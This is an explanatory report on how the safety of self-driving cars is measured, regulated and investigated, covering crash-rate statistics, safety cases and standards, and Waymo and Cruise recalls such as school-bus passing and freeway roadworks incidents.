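A fleet's overall injury rate can hide a dangerous weakness, just as a detector's overall miss rate can hide an error slice. Suppose a certain layout of roadworks comes up once in a million miles, and Waymo's cars have an injury crash in 10% of those encounters, compared with 0.1% for human drivers. This would cause about 27 crashes in 271 million miles. The cars would be 100 times as dangerous as human drivers in that situation, but their overall injury rate could still be 82% below the human one.

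In that example, an analyst who grouped the crashes by circumstance would probably notice the 27. But if the situation came up only once in 20 million miles, the fleet would have met it about 14 times. Even if it had never crashed there, the true risk could be as high as 19% per encounter. How much we can learn about that risk depends on the number of encounters, and the other 271 million miles add no information about it.

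A new type of road raises the same problem. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets, and the company says its freeway mileage is still limited. Its record in the city can't show how its cars handle a closed freeway lane at 65 mph. The comparison also doesn't cover driving in heavy snow, since none of the five areas gets much. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a related reservation because the cars drive only on previously mapped urban roads.

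Even in the IIHS comparison, Waymo's cars and human drivers didn't use quite the same mix of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human crashes. Human mileage isn't available by speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues couldn't correct for this. They caution that the results may not apply to places where Waymo hasn't launched yet.

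### When can old miles count for new software?

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and several generations of hardware. The company pools them because dividing the data would leave too few crashes in each group. Researchers also pool data from several carmakers when they study emergency braking systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much good a technology has done, but the result may not reflect the safety of the latest version, which is the one passengers will ride in.

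Published totals change slowly when safety changes, because they include all earlier miles. Waymo's totals covered about 220 million miles through March 2026, when injury crashes were 82% below the benchmark (Waymo (2026)). If the injury crash rate had doubled over the next 51 million miles, the total through June would still have shown a 79% reduction, and a reader could easily take the difference for ordinary variation.

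Looking at each version separately has the opposite problem, because it can leave too few crashes to estimate a rate precisely. Kusano and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles through October 2023, and the figure through June 2026 is 0.67. This increase doesn't show that safety declined, because the earlier rate came from only about three crashes and the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2.

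If Waymo drove a new version for 16 million miles over four weeks, it would expect about 11 injury crashes at the old rate. If the true rate doubled, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change about 86% of the time. If the rate rose by 20%, the test would detect it only about 15% of the time. Serious crashes would be even less informative. If they became four times as common, the fleet would still have about an even chance of getting through the four weeks without one.

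Analysts can partly solve this by combining old and new data but giving the old miles less weight. If the old version had x₀ crashes in n₀ miles and the new one had x₁ in n₁, the combined rate is

(w·x₀ + x₁) / (w·n₀ + n₁)

where w is between 0 (ignore the old miles) and 1 (treat both versions as the same). Insurers use a similar method, called credibility weighting, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies it to driverless cars that move into new conditions.

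Suppose the new version has 20 injury crashes in its first 16 million miles, or 1.25 per million. With w = 1, the combined rate is 0.71 and nothing seems wrong, but with w = 0.1, it is 0.89. The answer depends mostly on w, and mileage alone can't determine what w should be.

The value of w should depend on what changed. Correcting one map leaves most of the car's behaviour intact, so nearly all the old miles remain relevant. Retraining an end-to-end network can alter its behaviour anywhere, and a new set of sensors changes the network's input. In those cases, developers need evidence that the new version behaves like the old one, for example from running both on the same recorded and simulated scenes, including those in which the old version crashed. If the two behave alike on city streets but differ at roadworks, developers can count only the old city miles. Miles from another operating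 domain should get little weight even if the software is identical.

Waymo instead argues that new versions can be trusted because it checks each one against its own safety criteria before release, and a good record on the road is evidence that these checks work. This makes sense if future changes resemble past ones, but the sample size is then the number of releases, not the number of miles driven. If 30 releases had passed the checks and all had proved safe, up to about 10% of similar releases could still be unsafe.

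## What else makes road testing difficult?

Some obstacles would remain even if a company could drive as many miles as it liked. Until a car can drive alone, someone has to supervise it, and that job gets harder as the car improves.

### Watching a car that rarely fails

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face and reported whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. The jumps came every few minutes, whereas a safety driver may go for weeks without having to prevent a crash.

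Suppose a test car would crash once every 1,000 miles if nobody intervened, and its driver fails to prevent 5% of those crashes. The car will crash about once every 20,000 miles. If engineers improve the car so that it would crash only once every 10,000 miles without intervention, but the driver becomes so inattentive that he or she fails to prevent half of those crashes, the car will still crash about once every 20,000 miles.

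Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, with reminders to look ahead and hold the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to respond. A camera that detects when drivers look away, as the safety driver in Tempe did, would not have prevented these crashes.

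Drivers also need time to take over from the car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They typically needed about 4.5 seconds, or 6 if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 25. At 45 mph, a car covers about 90 metres in 4.5 seconds. A safety driver who is already watching the road should respond much faster, but a lapse in attention can use up most of the time available.

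In April 2026, California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles, which its Department of Motor Vehicles summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The full text of the rules requires test drivers to have a good driving record and to practise recovering from hazardous situations. It also limits driving hours for people who test heavy trucks, but not for those who test cars. Choosing careful drivers probably helps, although they lose concentration too.

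### Risk without consent

Pedestrians near a test car can't refuse to take part in the test and may not know that it is under way, whereas patients who join a drug trial learn about the risks and can refuse. Before driverless tests begin in California, a company must send local authorities a written notice listing the roads, dates, hours and number of vehicles, but this requirement doesn't include getting consent from the authorities or residents. The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, which may compensate a victim but doesn't give anyone a choice beforehand.

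One reply is that human drivers also put people at risk without asking them, and that delaying a safer technology leads to more deaths. About 100 people die on US roads every day. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

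That calculation assumes that the cars are already safer than people, but nobody knows whether a prototype is. And delaying one company's tests by a month leads to more deaths only if it postpones the widespread use of safer cars. A small test, however, adds little total risk. Even at ten times the human death rate, 50,000 miles of driving would cause about 0.005 deaths on average, or one death in 200 such tests.

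The low average risk doesn't make road testing fair, since the company chooses the streets and hopes to profit while the people who live there bear some of the risk. A reasonable compromise is to require evidence that the car and its supervisor together are no more dangerous than ordinary traffic, and to stop the test if that evidence proves wrong.

### From the closed track to driverless service

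Developers can limit the risk by moving to public roads in stages. Each stage exposes different failures:

| Stage | What it can expose | What it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Failures in staged situations that testers can repeat | Situations that nobody thought to stage |
| Silent running | Missed objects and bad plans in real traffic | What would have happened if the car had followed those plans |
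| Supervised driving | Errors that build up as the car drives itself | How a failure would have ended if the driver had not intervened |
| Limited driverless driving | Failures to stop safely or get remote help | Very rare events, and conditions outside the permitted area |

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the software receives live sensor data and plans a path while a person drives. If the person brakes for a pedestrian and the software plans to continue, engineers can investigate the difference. But silent running is an open-loop test, even in live traffic, because the person's braking changes the sensor data the software receives next, while the software's own plan has no effect. Software that would have braked half a second too late may look fine, because by then the person has already slowed the car.

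When a supervising driver takes over from the software, engineers can't observe what would have happened otherwise. They can simulate it, but the result depends on how well they model other road users. California requires companies to report every takeover that responds to a relevant system failure, whatever the simulation predicts. The company still has to decide whether the driver was responding to a failure or just being cautious.

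Limited driverless driving is the first real test of how the car handles problems without a person inside to take over. For example, the car may stop in a traffic lane and be unable to continue. California calls this a vehicle immobilization and requires companies to report how long it lasted, how they moved the car, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.

In California, a company must test under controlled conditions, then drive at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. For heavy trucks, each minimum is 500,000 miles. Human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car with five times that rate would still have a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The mileage requirement can therefore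 reveal very unsafe systems, but it can't establish that a car is as safe as a human driver.

A company testing driverless cars must also apply again before making certain changes, such as using a new type of road, extending the area or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. The company must have driven at least 25,000 supervised miles across the new operating conditions. Retraining the driving network isn't one of the listed changes, even though it could change the car's behaviour anywhere it drives.

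### Who gives permission, and who can stop a test?

The rules differ in how much a company must show before it drives in public and how much the authorities learn afterwards.

| | What the company must show | What it must report | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Controlled tests, a safety case and the required mileage | Collisions, system failures, hard braking, immobilizations and mileage | The DMV, immediately if there is an imminent hazard |
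| US federal government | That the vehicle meets equipment standards or has an exemption | Certain crashes, within five days or monthly | NHTSA, through recalls and the terms of exemptions |
| European Union | Type approval for commercial use; national rules for tests | Safety-relevant events in service | Approval authorities and national governments |
| United Kingdom | For trials, a legal vehicle, insurance and a person ready to take over | Information requested after an incident | Police for unlawful trials; ministers for authorised self-driving vehicles |

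California distinguishes testing from deployment mainly by who uses the car and whether they pay. According to the California DMV, deployment includes carrying passengers for a fee. Members of the public may ride in a test car, but only for free.

On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, California also requires companies to report any braking that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by 3 m/s or more. Each report must include what the car detected, even if that was "no recognized object", and how far away it was. These reports provide data on needless braking and could help analysts find phantom objects, but they leave out slower streets, where many of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS comparison happened.

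The DMV can reduce the size of a fleet, limit where and when it operates, or require a person in the car. It must normally give 15 days' notice before suspending a permit, unless the danger is imminent. Police officers can report traffic violations to the company, which has 72 hours to notify the DMV. Emergency officials can order cars to leave an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

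The federal government does not license driving software. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal equipment standards, and need an exemption for any that do not, such as a vehicle without a steering wheel. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that between 2016 and 2025 the agency exempted more than 460 imported self-driving vehicles for research and demonstrations.

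In July 2026, NHTSA gave Zoox the first commercial exemption for a passenger-carrying robotaxi without manual controls, on condition that it keeps reporting data, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and NHTSA can change the operating terms as the technology develops or problems appear. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million project to help write the first federal performance standards for self-driving vehicles, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

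In the EU, national governments permit road tests, and vehicles need separate approval for commercial use. Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to submit test evidence and have their safety management audited. It gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, this is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the rate for human drivers in the US. By the calculation in the previous section, a fleet would have to drive about 900 million miles without a death to demonstrate that it meets the target, so approval has to rest largely on other evidence.

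In the UK, companies can run supervised trials without a special permit, and the person ready to take over can be outside the vehicle. The government's code of practice asks companies to prepare a safety case and publish a version of it. For vehicles that will legally drive themselves, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". As with Waymo's standard of a sober, attentive driver, there is no crash rate for such drivers to compare with. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027.

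California's rules may not last. NHTSA wants national standards to replace what it calls a patchwork of state laws. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the Teamsters union has promised legal action and that federal law may override some of California's design requirements.

### What a safety case does

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a company that wants to run self-driving taxis on city streets, the main claim is that the taxis don't pose an unreasonable risk there. The company might support this by claiming that the cars detect cyclists early enough to brake, and its evidence might include recorded drives, simulations and track tests.

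Failure analysis can test such a claim as well as support it. If a search for error slices shows that the detector misses 40% of partly hidden cyclists at dusk, a low overall miss rate is no longer adequate evidence. The company can repair the detector, show that another sensor finds those cyclists, or stop operating at dusk, and it then has to update the safety case.

California requires companies to describe their safety case in a document covering 14 elements, including how they test for both known and unknown dangers and how they investigate the root causes of incidents. The DMV reviews the content and may consult outside experts. This goes further than the federal approach, which lets companies publish voluntary safety assessments that don't need NHTSA's approval. According to Covington, commenters objected that California was asking for more than the industry's definition of a safety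 case requires, but the DMV rejected the objection.

A safety case can still be wrong, especially since the company writes it and selects the evidence. A convincing argument may depend on an assumption that could be false, such as that cameras and lidar fail independently. California also doesn't define "unreasonable risk", so the DMV has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### How the standards use failure analysis

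UL 4600, a US standard for judging the safety of autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Under the standard, companies choose measurements to check whether the claims in their safety case still hold once the cars are operating. If the safety case is based on one needless hard stop per 10,000 miles and the fleet makes five, the company must investigate the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

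ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers repair known hazards and search for unknown ones to make the remaining risk acceptably small. One possible criterion for acceptable risk is that the system is at least as safe as what it replaces. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers break such a criterion down into measurable targets for particular kinds of scenario.

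Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, warn that a network can seem harmless under one standard and hazardous under another. ISO 26262, the standard for faults, rates a hazard by its severity S (up to 3), exposure E (up to 4) and controllability C (up to 3, with higher numbers meaning harder to control). When all three are at least 1, its table is equivalent to adding them:

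S + E + C = 7, 8, 9 or 10 gives level A, B, C or D

A hazard with a total of 6 or less needs only ordinary quality management. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a perception network wrongly classifies a road as suitable for hands-off driving, and the driver lets go of the wheel. The system is Level 2, so the driver remains responsible, and the fault analysis requires only quality management. But S and C are both 2, so ISO 21448 still requires a check of the remaining risk. To show what would follow if this risk were too high, Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that it was. The example therefore doesn't measure how dangerous such a network is.

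ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, complements the two older standards with guidance on AI in road vehicles. It covers properties such as robustness and the ability to generalise to new situations, and recommends measures including redundancy and more varied training data.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, proposed a way to combine the analysis of accidents with that of deliberate attacks. In their workflow, analysts:

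1. Define the system, here a camera network that passes detected objects to a planner.
2. List its functions and the things an attacker might target, such as sensor data.
3. Describe how each limitation of the network could cause an accident or help an attacker.
4. Rate accidents by severity, exposure and controllability, and attacks by impact and feasibility.
5. Assign each one a risk level.
6. Set safety goals and decide how to treat the security risks.

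They applied it to five limitations:

| Limitation | Possible accident | Possible attack | Highest security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | Missing an object in unfamiliar conditions | Placing an unfamiliar object in the road | High |
| Slow computation | Detecting a hazard too late to brake | Using flickering lights to slow perception | Medium |
| Lack of explanation | Failing to find a hidden fault | Causing errors that are hard to trace | Medium |
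| Implausible output | Swerving for a false obstacle | Inserting an object with an unrealistic shape | Medium |
| Poor robustness | Misclassifying an altered object | Hiding a vehicle with a sticker | High |

The table is useful because it shows that one weakness can require two kinds of protection. More varied training data may help a network recognise an unusual object, for example, but won't stop someone from tampering with that data. The risk levels are less useful, because Pavlitska and colleagues assigned them by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. They rated the feasibility of the sticker attack as medium, but altered traffic signs rarely fooled commercial cars in road tests, so such attacks may be harder than they assumed. The workflow also covers only cameras in a modular system, so analysts would have to adapt it for an end-to-end model.

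### What outside researchers can't examine

A safety case is hard to check without the company's data. Most outside researchers can't run the networks in commercial robotaxis or see the sensor logs from their failures. They can study openpilot, Apollo and the Alpamayo models, but a weakness in one may not exist in Waymo's software. They also can't repeat an event on the road, though with the full log they could run new software on the same sensor data, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

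Many perception experiments depend on public datasets such as nuScenes because anyone can reuse their raw sensor data. But nuScenes contains only about five and a half hours of driving. If the cars averaged 25 mph and had injury crashes at the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, a recording of that length would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of including one. The data also don't include the outputs of a commercial driving system, so they can't show how one fails.

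US crash reports cover real failures of commercial systems but contain little technical detail. NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it will receive about 5,400 reports a year of crashes involving systems at Level 3 or above. Companies have to report a crash within five days if, for example, someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. Reports of less serious crashes are due the following month.

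Crash reports to NHTSA can include unverified allegations, because the agency wants to hear about crashes while the evidence is fresh. For Level 2 systems, the number of reports also depends on how much data the cars transmit to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that receives detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, even if its cars are safer.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* allows companies to ask the agency to withhold three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. These fields are among the most important for failure analysis because, without them, a researcher may be unable to tell whether two similar crashes involved the same software, or whether a car had entered conditions it wasn't designed for.

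NHTSA has also declined to collect total mileage or reports of near misses. It argues that the programme is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that more reporting would increase the burden. It can request mileage during an investigation. The argument is somewhat persuasive for near misses, which are numerous and hard to define, but weaker for mileage, which California already requires every month from companies that test there. If each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report such crashes needed two hours a month to report mileage, this would add about 1,600 hours a year to a programme that already takes 19,208.

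Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. Detailed logs could reveal their methods to competitors, and videos may show people who never agreed to be recorded. Publishing a network would also help attackers, who could design a pattern to fool the model in the car instead of a research model. When California proposed letting outside experts review safety cases, commenters worried about confidentiality, and the DMV replied that contracts would protect the information.

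These reasons justify withholding a network's weights more than they justify withholding whether a car was inside its design domain. Contracts like California's could also give independent researchers access to sensor logs without publishing them. The state already requires test cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and companies must keep it for three years. Thirty seconds would cover the whole sequence of wrong labels in Tempe, but the requirement applies only when the car hits something, so a near miss with the same cause might leave no such recording.

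## What have investigations of driverless cars found, and did the repairs work?

When a company in the United States decides that its self-driving software has a safety defect, it must file a recall report with NHTSA. The report describes the defect, when the company learned of it and what the company changed. These reports are one of the few sources outside researchers have on why a commercial system failed. The cars rarely go to a garage, because the company can send them new software, sometimes months before it files the report.

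Waymo filed at least six such reports between May 2025 and November 2026. They concern gates, school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic. In at least two cases, the car first responded to the hazard and then did the wrong thing.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

Drivers in the US must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, close to students who were getting off. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

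Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its software has a rule against blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car could stop for a school bus, wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The rule predated the release and, according to Waymo, hadn't caused this behaviour before.

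Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, so the last car was repaired eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, roughly one per million miles, but no collisions, so a comparison of crash rates would have missed the fault.

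After the fix, the car prioritizes staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of the way, reversing the earlier order. Waymo doesn't mention any change to the new prediction method in its description of the fix. The same release included other improvements for driving near school buses, so later results can't show how much any one change helped.

Waymo said its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. This lowers the risk, but a child who walks out from in front of a bus may be hidden until the last moment. In January 2026, in a case that didn't involve a bus, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that crash too.

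### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approached a school bus in Austin, Texas, just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The car stopped, then contacted remote assistance, a service in which people advise driverless cars from a distance. The car's message read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

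Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, so matching human drivers would have been a low standard, at least on that street. Waymo's Safety Board had considered how often people pass buses in this way when it decided on the recall in December.

This incident doesn't look like the fault that Waymo had repaired. The car evidently needed help to determine whether the signals were on, and the human assistant gave the wrong answer. The assistant may have had a poor view or made a mistake. The human backup failed, as it did in Tempe, although this time the car had requested help.

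One safeguard would be to weigh the assistant's answer against the car's own evidence. Suppose the car's cameras put the chance of active signals at 80%. An assistant wrongly answers "no" for 2% of buses with active signals, and correctly answers "no" for 98% of buses without them. After a "no", the chance that the signals are on is

0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

That is still too high to justify driving past a bus carrying children when the alternative is usually a short wait. The car could send the question to a second person or stay stopped until the bus moves.

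### Did the school-bus repair work?

The repair was in doubt from the start. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after the update. The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three. The update took 12 days to reach every car, so the two counts may reflect different assumptions about which cars already had it.

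By late November, the district had documented 19 incidents, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told NPR that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The district wanted Waymo to stop driving when students travel to and from school. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would. Waymo was evidently still running at least some cars at those times on 12 January.

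On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. A Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the same figures. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

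A majority sounds damning, but it doesn't show that the repair had no effect. Let E₀ be the number of stopped school buses that the cars met before the repair, E₁ the number they met afterwards, and r the new failure rate divided by the old one. The share of incidents that come after the repair is then

rE₁ / (E₀ + rE₁)

The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If the cars met three times as many buses after the repair as before it, and the repair halved the failure rate (r = 0.5), 60% of the incidents would still come after the repair. Without the numbers of buses met before and after the repair (E₀ and E₁), nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can work out r.

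According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo responded that its cars have received no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging because the period includes the start of a new school year. However, schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation usually depends on a camera on the bus and a district that follows up.

The repair probably removed one cause and left others. Waymo described a fix for cars that wrongly determined they were in the way. That fix may have worked perfectly, but it could not help when a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Regulators and parents want to know whether the cars still pass stopped buses, and one of the cars passed a stopped bus on 12 January.

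### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway roadworks in 2026, and each time the company made a change that seemed to fix the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times | Freeway restrictions until Waymo improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New restrictions, then a recall and new software in June |
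| 1 October to 9 November | Entered closed lanes 11 times | California's freeway ban on 11 November and a second recall |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the April and May events. Waymo attributed the May events to the software "failing to recognize the construction zone" and wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It didn't say how many of the seven cars each cause applied to. Waymo also didn't say what the other hazards were, but if the lane ahead contained slow traffic or debris, the software may have treated an empty closed lane as safer.

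The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo first reported it on 12 June, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo told ABC7 Los Angeles that it had found "an area of improvement" (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). The new software recognised roadworks better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to flag planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

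Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars' repeated entry into active roadworks "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide.

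The June repair didn't stop cars from entering closed lanes. But the listed dates start on 1 October, so they don't show whether the repair was incomplete from the start or a later release brought the problem back. An engineer could check by running the June software on the sensor recordings from October. If that software also plans to enter the closed lanes, the repair was incomplete from the start.

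Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo called the new recalls standard steps in its approach to safety and was still working on a remedy. For now, its cars don't use freeways. This prevents the failure by shrinking the operational design domain, but leaves the weakness in the software.

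### Gates, floods and hand signals

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo described 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo began releasing the final fix in November 2024 but didn't file the recall, which covered 1,212 vehicles, until May 2025. It said the fix had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but gave no rates. The last listed collision happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still releasing the new software to its fleet, so it is unclear whether that car had it.

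Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the barriers or how it responded to them. Chains are hard to detect. Lidar beams that are 0.1 degrees apart are separated by more than 4 centimetres at 25 metres, so much of a thin chain can hang between two beams.

The main problem in the flooding recall of May 2026 was how the cars responded to flooding they had detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that slowed down but didn't stop when they detected a lane that might be too flooded to cross. Waymo gave all the affected cars an interim remedy.

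The other November 2026 recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers directed them by hand. Waymo had already updated the software when it filed the recall. Rivers reports that each November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871, which may be out of date because the June freeway recall gave the same number.

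### Cruise's pedestrian-dragging crash

Cruise's crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 caused more serious harm than any described in Waymo's recalls. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. It braked but ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

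Cruise explained the second movement in its recall report of November 2023, which covered 950 vehicles. After this kind of crash, the collision-detection software could make the car try to pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed still. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but did not classify or track her.

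Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay still after such a collision. It had estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, Cruise would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence to show that the repair had lowered the rate. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, so the repair was never tested this way.

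The crash also shows why regulators can't rely entirely on a company's own account. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

### What kind of failure was each one?

The table sorts the failures by their most likely cause: perception, prediction, priority between rules, or human assistance. It also lists a method that could plausibly have exposed each failure before it reached the public. Both columns are inferences from short descriptions, and the companies may have tried some of these tests.

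| Failure | Likely cause | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | Perception, and sometimes the response | Search for error slices among thin barriers |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction, then priority | Run the old and new releases on the same recorded bus stops |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Human assistance | Give assistants recorded scenes with known answers |
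| Flooded lanes | Priority between stopping and continuing | Simulate floods at increasing speeds |
| Phoenix ramp closures | Perception | Search for error slices among closure signs |
| Bay Area lane closures | Priority, perception or both | Add a hazard to the open lane and check that the car stays out of the closed one |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Unclear | Repeat the freeway tests on each new release |
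| Police hand signals | Perception or priority | Stage an officer who contradicts a green light |
| Cruise's dragging crash | Perception, then the wrong rule | Continue simulations after the first impact |

Of these faults, the 2025 school-bus fault seems the one that ordinary testing was most likely to catch. Waymo must have had many recordings of its cars waiting correctly for school buses. Replaying them with the August release would have shown whether the new software planned to leave early. This open-loop test is good enough because the recording stays valid until the car moves. Waymo could then have searched for situations that the old release handled and the new one didn't, as Lee proposed for stress testing, to cover bus stops that weren't in the recordings.

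A standard stress test would probably have missed the Cruise crash. The crosswalk study by Koren and colleagues rewarded its search most for finding a collision, which gave no incentive to explore what the car would do afterwards. A tester would have had to continue the simulation with a person lying under the car and model what the car's sensors would register with the person there.

Better average precision would have helped with the gates and perhaps the ramp signs, but not with a car that detected a flooded lane and kept going. On this reading, at least three of the nine failures happened after the system had detected the important object or hazard, even if it later lost track of it. The sample is small and uneven, since it includes only failures that became public. But it suggests that developers should search for error slices in the car's decisions as well as its detections, for example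 by grouping every case in which the car stopped correctly and then started again too soon.

The right test is also much easier to identify after a failure, and few engineers would have thought of every case in the table beforehand. Comparing each new release with the old one on all stored recordings is a more convincing remedy because it doesn't require anyone to predict a specific problem, such as errors around school buses.

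### How many clean encounters would show that a repair worked?

The 3/n rule also works for repairs if n counts encounters with the situation the cars used to handle wrongly, instead of miles. Suppose a car used to pass one in every 500 stopped school buses. After about 1,500 encounters without a failure (3 × 500), the company could say with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 500. Showing that it had fallen by at least 90% would take about 15,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurred during the test, the company would need about 2,400 encounters instead of 1,500 to show any fall.

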